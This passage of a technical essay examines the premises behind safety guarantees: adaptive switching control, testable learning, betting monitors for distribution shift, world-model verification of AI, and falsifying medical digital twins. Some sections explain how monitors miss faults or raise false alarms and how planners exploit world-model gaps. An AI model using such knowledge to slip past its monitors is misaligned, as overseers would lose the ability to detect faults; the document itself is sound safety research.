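If the algorithm had kept the good gain, the bad gain's cost would have stayed below 3 for ever. Dehghani and colleagues prove more generally that a destabilising candidate's cost need not grow without limit if the command, u and y all stay bounded during the run and each candidate's inverse is stable.

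The reason is that the algorithm computes the fictitious reference backwards from a record in which nothing diverged. Even an unstable loop stays bounded under certain commands if it starts in exactly the right state, and the algorithm always arrives at one of these commands. For the gain of 0.5, that command is sin t + 3 cos t, apart from a start-up term. Almost any other command would have made the output diverge, but none was tested in the record.

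Data recorded under one controller can falsify another before it is connected, as in the three-step example, but they are not guaranteed to falsify every destabilising candidate. The convergence theorem doesn't need that guarantee, because a destabilising controller will be detected once it is in use, if the resulting signals grow faster than the command. The theorem therefore allows for cases where the algorithm discovers that a controller is dangerous by using it.

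The switching rule compares controllers' costs and uses no fixed standard, although the definitions of falsification do. Safonov and Tsao's standard is the specification, and the later papers call a controller falsified if its cost exceeds a level γ. Safonov told Dehghani and colleagues that γ is determined afterwards, as the final controller's limiting cost. Whether a γ set in advance would keep a good controller depends on the initial state. In the run from rest, the good gain's cost never exceeds 5, so an engineer who had set γ to 6 and switched only after a falsification would have kept it. From an initial state of 10, the same rule would have discarded the good gain almost immediately.

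Dehghani and colleagues suggest setting γ at a level an engineer would find unacceptable, such as inputs with 100 times the energy of the command, and note that γ needs tuning for other initial states. They would then choose the candidate with the lowest cost, as long as that cost is below γ. This rule still selects the bad gain in their example, because its cost is below 3.

### Whether eventual stability is enough

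A defender of the method can reply that the algorithm found the stabilising controller after finitely many switches and kept it, as the theorem guarantees. Dehghani and colleagues agree that the large signals should not be mistaken for instability. They also doubt that any other algorithm could avoid such episodes without assumptions about the machine.

The reply is correct about the theorem, but the theorem's notion of stability doesn't limit how large the constants can be, so even a control signal of 1,228,000 satisfies it. Wang and Safonov call an adaptive controller "safe" if it never fails to stabilise the machine when some candidate could. In most safety requirements, however, "safe" means that the machine never enters a dangerous state, and a single excursion is a failure even if the machine later recovers.

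A real machine may not recover. Suppose its actuator can't deliver an input larger than 100. If y exceeds 100, the rate y + u is positive for every available input, so y keeps growing whichever controller is used. In the run that started at 10, the control signal was 7,483 under the gain of 0.5, so the output was about 15,000 from its target. With the limited actuator, the good gain could have stabilised the machine at the start but not by the time the algorithm returned to it. The algorithm's mistake would therefore have made the premise that some candidate stabilises the machine false, although it was true at the start.

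A finite record also cannot refute that premise in its original form, because every cost is finite at every finite time, and even if all the costs are rising, one might still level off. If the engineer fixes γ beforehand, the data can falsify every controller on the list, which corresponds to an empty feasible set. Van Helvoort and colleagues' algorithm stops in this case, but someone still has to decide what controls the machine afterwards.

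Dehghani and colleagues remark that it makes sense to assume that at least one candidate is stabilising if the designer knows something about the machine. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that the method is free of assumptions. An engineer who knew nothing about the machine would have no reason to believe that either 2 or 0.5 would work. The method replaces an assumption about the machine with the assumption that the list contains a suitable controller. The new assumption is weaker, because it may hold even when every available model is wrong, but it is also harder to test.

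### Repairs

Several later papers widen the conditions under which the theorem holds. The original method inverts each candidate controller to compute r̃. If the inverse is unstable, the slightest noise makes r̃ grow without limit, and the candidate's cost tends to 1 whatever the data. In the example with gains 2 and 0.5, such a candidate would have had a lower cost than either. Dehghani and colleagues solve this by splitting each controller into two stable parts, with the command entering between them, so the calculation needs no unstable inverse.

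*Unfalsified Adaptive Control With Weak Cost-detectability* (Cheong, 2011) addresses the problem that a large fictitious command hides poor behaviour. If the command can enter the loop at several points, many combinations of signals could explain the same record. Cheong's cost divides by the size of the smallest combination, which makes the cost higher. The cost then loses half of cost-detectability, because a bounded cost for the final controller still implies stability, but stability no longer implies a bounded cost. Cheong proves that the first implication is enough for the convergence theorem, as long as some candidate's cost stays bounded.

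One candidate controller in Cheong's example has a gain of 1 + r, where r is the command. While the command is 2, the gain is 3 and the controller stabilises the machine. At 500 seconds the command changes to −2, so the gain becomes −1 and the controller destabilises the machine. Under the older cost, this controller was in use when the command changed, having performed well for more than eight minutes. The new cost made the algorithm converge faster in this example, but it would not have prevented the mistake with the gains of 2 and 0.5. On that record, by Cheong's formula, the bad gain's cost stays below 3 while the good gain's rises to about 3.7.

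Noise is another difficulty. *Adaptive Control* (2024) warns that in the related approach of switching between models, noise and unmodelled dynamics may make the switching continue forever, and that this can cause instability even when each loop is stable on its own. *Publications by Michael G. Safonov* lists a 2010 paper he wrote with Giorgio Battistelli, Edoardo Mosca and Pietro Tesi on the stability of unfalsified switching in noisy environments.

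The same list includes papers on costs that can fall from 2012 and on costs with a fading memory from 2014. Safonov briefly discusses research on fading-memory costs for machines that change over time. If a machine's motor weakens, old data may count against a controller that has since become the right one, and a running maximum never discounts them. Fading memory would also have reduced the good gain's early penalty in the run that started at 10. But if costs can fall, a controller's cost doesn't have to be higher each time the algorithm adopts it, so the simple argument that the switching must stop no longer applies.

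### A known fallback

If a system must never fail, the engineer can require a controller already known to be stabilising, rather than assume only that some controller on the list is good. *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (2022) uses such a controller as a fallback. An untested controller runs the machine as long as its command differs from the fallback's by less than a threshold M. When the difference reaches M, the fallback takes over for a fixed number of steps. The machine therefore behaves as if the fallback were always controlling it, with a disturbance of at most M added to the fallback's commands.

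In the example with two gains, suppose the fallback is the gain of 2, M is 3, and the algorithm checks the difference continuously. The output then changes at the rate −y + 2r plus a term between −3 and 3. If the machine starts at rest and the command stays between −1 and 1, the output never exceeds 5 in size, however long the algorithm keeps trying the bad gain. The published theorem covers systems with random disturbances and limits the average cost instead of the largest deviation. *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (2022) tested the idea on a simulated chemical plant with a controller that was learning from data. The cost stayed finite even early on, when the learned controller was destabilising, and the extra cost from switching faded as the controller improved.

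The convergence theorem assumes only that a good controller exists, but the fallback method also requires the engineer to know which one it is. That knowledge usually comes from a model of the machine, which reintroduces the assumptions about model error that unfalsified control was meant to avoid.

Recent work mostly accepts such premises. Hühnerbein and colleagues cite Safonov and Tsao, but their method tests models and disturbance bounds instead of controllers. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) proves that an adaptive system's signals stay bounded from any initial condition. The proof assumes that some fixed controller setting would make the machine match a chosen reference model exactly, and that each actuator has an unknown strength but a known direction. The theorem in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe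 Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* also depends on an assumption about the uncertain effect of the inputs.

Even a rough premise of this kind would have prevented the switch to the gain of 0.5. Suppose the premise is that the output changes at the rate ay + u, with a between 0.6 and 1.5. Then the gain of 0.5 is destabilising and the gain of 2 is stabilising for every possible a, so the engineer can rule out the gain of 0.5 before switching the machine on. If the range for a is wrong, a record of u and y may falsify it.

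## Statistical premises: algorithms that test their own assumptions

A record can contradict an assumed range for a machine's parameters, but no finite record can strictly contradict the premise that the machine's noise is Gaussian, because Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large. If the standard deviation is 1, an error of 6 or more in either direction has a probability of about two in a billion. An engineer who finds one among a thousand readings should conclude that the premise is false, but only because such a large error would be so improbable if the noise were Gaussian.

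Tests of probabilistic premises therefore reject them at a stated error rate instead of falsifying them. A test has level α if it rejects a true premise with probability at most α. The level does not determine the test's power, which is the probability that it rejects a false premise. For example, a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 1% of the time has a level of 1%, but its power is also only 1%.

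### Premises that defeat every test

For some premises, no test does better than one that rejects at random. In 1956 Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved this for statements about a mean when the only restriction on the distribution is that its mean is finite. Suppose the premise is that a machine drifts by 0 or less per run on average, but the true average is 1. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a drift of −2 billion to the true distribution lowers its mean to about −1. The altered distribution satisfies the premise, so a test with a level of 1% rejects it at most 1% of the time. But a thousand readings from the altered distribution have only a one-in-a-million chance of containing the rare value, and without it they are distributed exactly like readings from the true one. The test can therefore reject the true distribution only barely more than 1% of the time. Repeating the argument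 with ever rarer and more extreme values lowers this limit to 1%.

The premise that the mean is finite is just as hard to test. A distribution with no finite mean can be given one by cutting it off at some enormous value. If the cut-off is high enough, the original and cut-off distributions will be almost impossible to tell apart from a record of any given length.

A hard limit on the readings removes the difficulty. If the drift always lies between −10 and 10, a rare value can barely move the mean, so the average of the readings gives a useful test. But this limit is another premise, and as with any noise bound, it may be too low in a way that is undetectable from the data.

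Data also cannot confirm the exact shape of a distribution. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) note in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* that no finite sample is enough to tell a Gaussian distribution from every distribution that is far from it. For example, one can draw a trillion points from a Gaussian and define a new distribution that picks one of them with equal probability each time. The two distributions are as far apart as possible, because the trillion points have total probability 1 under the new distribution and 0 under the Gaussian. Yet 10,000 draws from the new distribution have a 99.995% chance of containing no repeated point, and without a repeat they look exactly like Gaussian draws. The same construction works for a larger sample if the list of points is longer.

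### Testing what the guarantee needs

A guarantee rarely depends on its premise being exactly true, so an engineer can test a weaker condition. Suppose a machine has 10,000 settings, of which at most 100 are faulty, and nobody knows which. The premise is that people use all the settings equally often, in which case at most 1% of uses involve a faulty setting. The engineer only has to guarantee that this share is below 15%. Examining a setting takes a lot of work, but recording which settings people use takes little.

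The engineer records 1,000 uses and counts the pairs of uses that share a setting. If the premise is true, about 50 of the 499,500 pairs should match. Concentrated use produces more matches, so if 15% or more of the uses went to 100 settings or fewer, the expected number would be at least 149. The engineer accepts the premise if at most 80 pairs match.

Now suppose people never use 2,000 of the settings and use the rest equally. The premise is false, but the test will probably accept because the expected number of matches is only 62. The guarantee still holds, because at most 1.25% of uses are faulty. Acceptance is evidence for the guarantee whether or not the premise is true. If half of all uses went to 100 settings, there would be about 1,260 matches and the test would reject, even if all 100 were sound.

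A guarantee can be true well before there is enough data to support it. An example adapted from *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) uses a classifier that always predicts the most common label it has seen. If all inputs are equally likely, a single labelled example is enough to make the classifier accurate on average. Certifying that accuracy takes about √n unlabelled inputs, where n is the number of possible inputs, because smaller samples will probably contain no repeats whether or not the inputs are equally likely. With 10,000 possible inputs, that is about 100.

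### Pairing a tester with a learner

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan generalized this idea into a framework now called testable learning. Their main example is a halfspace, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. An agnostic learner has to find a classifier whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best halfspace, even if the labels are wrong in an arbitrary pattern. If the inputs are Gaussian with d coordinates, this takes roughly d^(1/ε²) time. Without an assumption about the inputs, every known algorithm takes time exponential in d.

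A tester and a learner form a valid pair if they meet two conditions:

- For any distribution of data that the tester accepts with probability at least 1/4, the learner achieves an error of at most opt + ε with high probability.
- If the inputs really are Gaussian, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.

Repeating the test can bring both probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as the engineer likes. The first condition covers every distribution, including those that violate the assumption. The second rules out a tester that always rejects.

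The tester for halfspaces first checks that few inputs have a very large coordinate and discards those that do, so that rare, huge values don't distort the averages it computes next, as they did in Bahadur and Savage's argument. It then multiplies together up to a certain number of coordinates, repeats allowed, and compares the average of each such product with its Gaussian value. For example, the square of a coordinate should average 1, its fourth power 3, and the product of two different coordinates 0.

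These averages are enough because the learner fits a polynomial to the labels, which succeeds if some low-degree polynomial is close to the best halfspace on most inputs. The usual proofs of this closeness assume Gaussian inputs, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan found one that needs only that inputs rarely lie far out in any direction and don't cluster near any flat boundary. The averages imply both. The distribution on a long list of Gaussian points would therefore pass the test, and the learner would do well on it, even though it is as far from Gaussian as a distribution can be.

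Measuring the learner's error on fresh data cannot replace a tester. An error of 25% could mean that the inputs violated the assumption and the learner missed a nearly perfect halfspace, or that the assumption holds and no halfspace has an error below 24%. A valid tester must reject in the first case and accept in the second.

Not every learner has an efficient tester. For convex sets instead of halfspaces, a learner for Gaussian inputs can run in time that grows roughly like d to the power √d, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any valid tester-learner pair needs time exponential in d. The difficulty comes from the distribution on a list of points. In many dimensions, almost none of the points lies between the others, so a convex set can include any selection of them and leave out the rest. A learner can therefore only guess the labels of points it hasn't seen, even though some convex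 set fits them all. The tester would have to reject this distribution, but it can't tell it from a true Gaussian without exponentially many samples.

Later work made the tests faster and the assumptions broader. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) gave the first tester-learner pair for halfspaces that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. With arbitrary labels and Gaussian inputs, its error is at most a constant multiple of opt, plus ε. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (Koehler and Wu, December 2025) proved that low-degree polynomials approximate many smooth functions well under a wide range of input distributions. One application is a testable learner for sub-Gaussian data, in which extreme values are at least about as rare as in Gaussian data. This premise is more realistic,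 since few real data sets are exactly Gaussian.

### Testing assumptions about wrong labels

Faster learning algorithms often make assumptions about the labels as well as the inputs. In *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025) asked whether an algorithm can test assumptions about label noise. In random classification noise, every label has the same probability of being wrong. In Massart noise, an adversary chooses the probability separately for each input, up to a fixed maximum. In adversarial noise, the labels can be wrong in any pattern.

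With Gaussian inputs, the time needed to learn a halfspace with an error of at most opt + ε compares as follows:

| Noise model | Ordinary learning | Learning with a test of the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Massart, maximum rate a fixed amount below 1/2 | polynomial | polynomial |
| Random classification noise, rate exactly 1/2 | trivial | super-polynomial |
| Adversarial | about d to the power 1/ε² | about d to the power 1/ε² |

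Nobody can test the noise model directly, because estimating how often noise flips an input's label requires several labels for that input, and continuous inputs never repeat. Goel and colleagues instead test whether any other halfspace could be much better than the learner's candidate.

Suppose the proposed halfspace mislabels 30% of the data, and a rival disagrees with it on 10% of the inputs. If the proposal's mistakes are spread evenly, the rival would correct mistakes on 3% of all inputs and introduce new ones on 7%. The rival can have lower error only if the proposal's mistakes are concentrated in the region where the two disagree. The tester therefore cuts the data into thin slices parallel to the proposed boundary and checks averages of products of coordinates within each slice. These checks limit the concentration for all possible rivals at once. Data with Massart noise passes because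 the adversary can lower the noise rate in some regions but can't raise it above the maximum anywhere.

If the tester accepts, the proposed halfspace has an error within ε of the best possible on that data set. This holds for arbitrary data, even if the inputs aren't Gaussian, the noise isn't Massart and the examples aren't independent. The earlier algorithm by Gollakota and colleagues achieved the same error bound for Massart noise, but it tested only the inputs and assumed the noise model without testing it.

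Testing can be much harder than learning when the noise rate is exactly 1/2. Every label is then a coin toss, so every classifier has an error of 50% and a learner may output anything. But a tester has to accept such data, which certifies that no halfspace does noticeably better than 50%. Some data sets contain a hidden halfspace that does better, and no known efficient algorithm can tell them from coin tosses. Goel and colleagues prove that testable learning takes super-polynomial time in this case, assuming that learning with errors, a standard problem in lattice cryptography, is hard.

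### Testers that may abstain

*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, November 2026) extended the framework to property testing, where an algorithm decides from a few evaluations whether a function has some property or is far from every function that has it. Two functions are far apart if they disagree on more than a fraction ε of inputs, so the answer depends on how the inputs are distributed. The paper's testers can accept, reject or abstain. An accept or reject answer must be correct with a stated probability for every input distribution, and the tester may not abstain if the inputs follow the distribution it was designed for.

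For some properties, a tester can check its assumption with few extra queries. One example is being a conjunction, which is a rule such as "x₁ and not x₄". A tester that assumes uniformly distributed inputs can recognise conjunctions with a number of queries that does not depend on the number of variables n, even if it must also check that assumption. A tester that works for all distributions needs about n^(1/3) queries.

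A function is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Testing whether a function is monotone takes about √n queries if the inputs are uniform. A tester that must also avoid wrong answers on other distributions needs a number of queries that grows exponentially in at least n^(1/4), even if it may abstain on those distributions.

A companion paper by the same group, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), gives a tester for halfspaces that needs about n^(2/3) queries, compared with about n for a tester without assumptions. It also shows that the usual premise of exactly Gaussian inputs is fragile. Under that premise, about √n labelled samples are enough to test for a halfspace, but if the variance may differ between directions by even a small constant factor, every tester that uses only samples needs at least about n^(2/3).

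### Betting against exchangeability

Many guarantees for machine learning systems assume less about the data distribution, except that it stays the same. Conformal prediction, for example, turns a model's prediction into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. Independent observations from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. If the distribution changes after deployment, exchangeability fails and the 90% probability may no longer hold.

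An engineer can test exchangeability while the system runs. The engineer gives each observation a score, such as the size of the prediction error. The observation's conformal p-value is the rank of its score among all scores so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable and the software breaks ties at random, the p-values are independent and uniform. If errors start to grow, the p-values tend to be close to 1.

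Now imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. After each p-value p, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by a factor such as

*1 + (p − 0.5).*

For uniform p-values this factor averages 1, so the bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. If a gambler who stops on reaching 100 had more than a 1% chance of getting there, the expected wealth would exceed 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is impossible with fair bets. This is Ville's inequality. An engineer who rejects exchangeability when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often anyone checks it.

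The gambler has to bet on the p-values alone. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that if the bets could depend on the full data, the only wealth process that is fair under exchangeability would be constant, so the test would have no power.

### How long an alarm takes

Suppose that every p-value after a change is 0.9. The factor above is then 1.4, and if the change comes at the start, the gambler's wealth reaches 100 after 14 observations. Later changes take longer to detect because gains and losses multiply, so even fair bets lose money in a typical run. Over 1,000 uniform p-values, the gambler's wealth typically falls to about e⁻⁴⁵. If the change comes after those 1,000 observations, the alarm takes about 150 more. If it comes after 10,000, the alarm takes about 1,360 more.

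Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the standard method can have delays proportional to the length of the quiet period. They instead divide the initial 1 among many gamblers who start betting at different times. A gambler who starts just after the change has a tiny stake but has lost none of it during the quiet period. In the example, with the division proposed by Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, this gambler alone reaches 100 after 47 observations if the change follows 1,000 quiet ones, and after 56 if it follows 10,000. Both papers prove that the delay must grow with the logarithm of the quiet period if the probability of ever raising a false alarm is to stay below a fixed limit.

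Liu and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier that received up to 8,000 clean images before corrupted ones began. They compared each new score with a fixed reference set, so that corrupted images could not gradually make later ones look normal. With 1,000 reference images, a 5% limit on false alarms and 8,000 clean images before the change, the method took a median of 51 images to detect the corruption, compared with 245 for an earlier betting method. The new method detected 82% of the changes within 100 images.

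*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how many observations it took to detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels, using three data sets about medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. With a 1% limit on false alarms, betting on p-values took between 115 and 192 observations on average, while tracking the rate of wrong predictions directly took between 475 and 813. A variant of the betting method, for engineers who can tolerate an average of no more than one false alarm in 20,000 observations, took 102 to 157.

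Even the shorter delays would be too long for a system in which one wrong prediction can cause an accident. They are acceptable in systems that make many small decisions, where harm builds up slowly enough for someone to retrain the model.

### Alarms about harmless changes

A change in the data doesn't always make predictions worse. In one of Prinster and colleagues' experiments, a change in the mix of people in the medical data made the prediction ranges contain the true value more often. The standard test still raised an alarm, which was correct because the data were no longer exchangeable. *WATCH* avoids such alarms by estimating how the inputs have shifted and reweighting the p-values to match. It therefore tests the weaker premise that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and the estimated shift is accurate.

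The weaker premise made the theory easier to get wrong. Early versions of the paper stated that the reweighted p-values are independent, but Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations. They added the missing condition that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Their application satisfies this condition, so the experimental results still hold.

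Conversely, a harmful change may not affect the scores. Liu and colleagues point out that a monitor's power depends on whether its score reveals the change. If the score is the classifier's confidence and a fault makes the classifier wrong but equally confident, the p-values stay uniform and the monitor can't detect the fault.

A monitor can also raise false alarms because its own premise fails. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast the next 96 steps of a series, such as electricity use. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 steps, so one unusual stretch affects many scores in a row. In a simulation where nothing changed and the forecasts were as good as possible, a betting monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms should have raised an alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It raised one in 2 or 3 runs when every forecast had fresh data,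 but in 58 or 59 when the data overlapped.

The alarms correctly indicated that the scores were not exchangeable, but the engineer wanted to know whether the forecasts had become worse. Using only every 96th forecast restores the guarantee in this simulation, but each new score then takes 96 times as long to arrive. Han and colleagues also found that a model that keeps learning from new data can absorb a lasting change within one forecast period. The change then no longer appears in the scores that the model's monitor uses, while the errors of the original, frozen model stay high and can still trigger an alarm.

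## World models and simulators as premises

A betting monitor compares predictions with the outcomes of actions a system has taken. A guarantee given beforehand also needs predictions about actions not yet taken and everything they could affect. For an AI system that drives a car or runs a laboratory, the premise that supplies these predictions is a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to the system's actions.

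Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build guarantees for AI from three parts:

- a world model, which predicts the consequences of the AI's outputs;
- a safety specification, which states which consequences are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

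The AI can stay a black box because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of traffic rules, and the world model would describe the car's parts, other road users, the road and the weather.

Like any proof about a model, the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. In Li and colleagues' formula, the verifier establishes Ĝ. The definition also requires, as part of A, that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much.

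Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple case to show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours at one decision a second, this lower bound is 99% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in 10,000. The proof is the same in both cases, and ε has to come from evidence about the world. As with the noise recordings, supporting an ε of one in a million would take millions of independent steps without an error, and that evidence would apply only to steps like those recorded.

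### Obtaining, checking and updating the model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if engineers could build them. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited, and that a language model might write as programs, rank higher. Models proven to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics, meaning that they allow whatever physics allows, rank higher still. The top level uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

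A world model written as a readable program is easier to check than a black-box simulator, because an auditor can object to a particular line of the program, while engineers can only compare the simulator with data. A model derived from physics would leave the least to check, but it would require immense computation. Even a perfect physical model would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from the laws of physics, so somebody has to infer them from data.

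Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a readable world model may be easier to obtain than a readable AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But the rules of chess are complete by definition, and the designer of a household robot has no comparable list of rules to copy.

Comparing a model with data is also difficult because the AI uses the model to choose its actions. Suppose a robot's world model is right about 990 of 1,000 possible routes, and the other ten run through a glass wall that is missing from the model. In a test on randomly chosen routes, the model would be about 99% accurate. But the ten routes look like shortcuts, so a planner designed to pick the fastest route will always choose one of them.

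*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a review of 163 works, describes an experiment in which an optimiser adjusted the last layer of a learned model of a cart that balances a pole. The adjustment deliberately made the controller that relied on the model perform much worse, even though the model's fit to held-out data did not decline. The review also warns that a model whose stated uncertainty is right on average may still be overconfident about the plans that a planner selects.

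Dalrymple and colleagues propose a runtime monitor for the world model, with a trustworthy backup controller. They also suggest guarantees that expire, after which the system must pass verification again or stop. Expiry keeps n small in the formula above but does not reduce ε.

Continued training during operation may make a world model more accurate, but a proof about the old model does not cover the new one. Wang and colleagues point out that a new model of the dynamics can invalidate the error margins that other safeguards use. They found little direct evidence on automatically re-certifying continually updated world models. The adaptation studies they reviewed show that a system can adjust to new conditions, but this does not establish that its safety properties survive the adjustment.

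### Treatments that patients did not receive

Some world models, called digital twins, simulate one particular process, such as an engine or a patient's body. A doctor might use one to predict how a patient would respond to each of several treatments. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) call a twin correct if its outputs have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions. They ask whether records of past cases can show that a twin is correct.

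Suppose that 100 patients have the same illness. Doctors gave 60 of them a drug, and 54 of the 60 (90%) recovered. The twin has to predict how many of the 100 would recover if all of them received the drug. The 90% rate may be too high for the whole group, because the doctors may have withheld the drug from patients who looked frail without recording their frailty. If only 10 of the 40 untreated patients would have recovered with the drug, the right answer is 64%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives a similar example of a hidden cause, in which earlier illnesses influence both the treatment and the patient's response to it.

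The record cannot settle the question because it would look the same whether all 40 untreated patients would have recovered with the drug or none would have. Data on a million patients in the same proportions would not help. Cornish and colleagues state a theorem, well known in causal inference, that such data do not determine what a treatment would do unless every patient received it or further assumptions are made, so the data alone cannot be used to certify the twin.

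They can still contradict it. If everyone received the drug, at least the 54 patients who recovered on it would recover, and at most 94 would, because six took the drug and did not recover. The true rate is therefore between 54% and 94%, whatever the hidden causes. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. They treat four possible twins as follows, if the right answer is 64%:

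| Twin's prediction if everyone gets the drug | Difference from the treated patients' 90% | Result from the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 points | falsified |
| 64% (correct) | 26 points | unfalsified |
| 90% | none | unfalsified |
| 97% | 7 points | falsified |

An engineer who compared each twin with the treated patients would choose the third twin and reject the correct one. The bounds never exclude the correct twin, though they don't identify it either.

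The gap between the bounds equals the share of patients who did not receive the treatment, here 40%. Treatments often come in sequences, and few patients receive exactly the sequence being studied, so the bounds can be very wide. Cornish and colleagues extended the bounds to subgroups defined by how patients respond during the sequence, which can narrow them.

For example, suppose the plan is to give two doses an hour apart, and 50 of 100 patients received both. The bounds for the whole group are 50 percentage points apart. They are closer together for patients whose blood pressure is still low after the first dose. Of the 80 patients who received that dose, 50 still had low pressure, and 45 of those received the second dose. The 20 who missed the first dose must stay in the calculation, because nobody knows how their pressure would have responded. That makes 70 patients, of whom 45 followed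 the plan, so the bounds are 25/70, or about 36 percentage points, apart.

Supporting stronger conclusions about a twin requires stronger assumptions. If a trial assigns treatments at random, hidden causes cannot influence the choice, and the results can in principle support the twin's predictions for the treatments in the trial. The same is true if the recorded states and the action fully determine each new state. Cornish and colleagues say this assumption may be reasonable in some low-level physics and engineering settings. The dial example satisfied it, apart from noise, because the engineer chose the settings and nothing else affected the margin.

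### A test on intensive-care patients

Cornish and colleagues tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against the MIMIC-III records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The records cover each patient's first four hours in intensive care. Each hour's action combined a dose of intravenous fluids with a dose of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Each treatment had five dose levels, so there were 25 possible actions.

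They used 583 patients to choose what to test and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. For each chosen combination of treatments, patient subgroup and physiological quantity, they tested whether Pulse's average was below the lower bound or above the upper one. This gave 1,442 hypotheses about 14 quantities, which they tested with 26,115 simulated patients. The bounds are estimated from a finite set of records, so a rejection could be wrong, but the method limits the chance of any false rejection among all the hypotheses to 5%.

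The data rejected 85 hypotheses, including 24 about chloride in the blood, 21 about sodium, 13 about potassium and 10 about skin temperature. Pulse's values were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. A less conservative, approximate statistical method rejected 281. Manski's original bounds, which cannot use the patients' later condition, rejected only 22 of 690.

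A developer can use these results to decide where to look for errors, but can't identify the cause from them. Users can set seven starting values in Pulse, including heart rate and blood pressure, and the simulator sets ten others to defaults. All but two of the 85 rejections concern quantities that start at default values. Many of the errors may therefore come more from the starting values than from the simulated response to treatment. As in Duhem's account of experiments in physics, the test shows only that the combination of starting values and simulated response is wrong.

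The study did not reject the other 1,357 hypotheses, including all 162 about heart rate, but this is weak evidence that Pulse simulates heart rate well. With 25 possible actions in each of four hours, there are 390,625 possible treatment sequences, and the study tested only those that at least one of the 583 patients had received. For a sequence that no patient received, the bounds rule nothing out. Cornish and colleagues also warn that their results may mislead if the twin is later used under conditions that differ from those in the data.

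### Theories with no prior weight

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest learning a distribution over many theories of the world instead of a single model, because a single learned model is often confidently wrong in new situations. Each theory starts with a prior weight. Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescales all the weights so they sum to 1. A verifier could then require a plan to be safe under every theory that still has appreciable weight.

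The premise is that the true theory has a prior weight, w, above zero. The weighted average of all the theories then gives any record at least w times the probability that the true theory gives it. If we penalise each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the average's total penalty never exceeds the true theory's by more than ln(1/w). For a weight of one in a million, this limit is 13.8 however long the record is, so the average can't keep making much worse predictions than the true theory.

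This limit applies only to the kind of data in the record. In the drug example, all 40 untreated patients would have recovered with the drug under one theory, and none would have under another. Both theories can give the same probability to every record of this kind, so updating by Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of their weights from its prior value. The engineer's conclusion about giving everyone the drug therefore depends on the prior ratio chosen, even if one of the theories is true.

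If the prior gives the true theory a weight of zero, Bayes' rule leaves it at zero, because it updates weights by multiplication. Suppose a machine fails in 3% of its runs, but the prior contains only two theories, with equal weights and failure rates of 1% and 10%. After 1,000 runs with 30 failures, the odds favour the first theory by about 14 billion to one. An engineer who uses this prior and requires a failure rate below 2% will be practically certain that the machine meets the requirement, although it does not. Bayes' rule compares theories only with one another, and 1% fits the data better than 10%. In 1966 Robert Berk proved that, under suitable conditions, the weight concentrates on the theories whose predictions come closest to the truth, even if none of them is true.

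A theory can also be missing in practice even if the prior includes it. Exact Bayesian inference usually takes too much computation, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose neural networks that sample theories from an approximation. If the true theory has a weight of one in a million, even a perfect sampler has only about a 0.1% chance of including it among 1,000 samples.

A posterior predictive check can reveal that every theory in the prior is wrong. The engineer uses the updated weights to simulate many records, then counts how often a simulated record is at least as extreme as the real one. In the example, nearly all the weight is on a failure rate of 1%, so the simulated records contain about 10 failures in 1,000 runs. Thirty or more failures occur in about one in five million simulated records. The engineer can therefore reject both theories, which is not possible with Bayes' rule alone.

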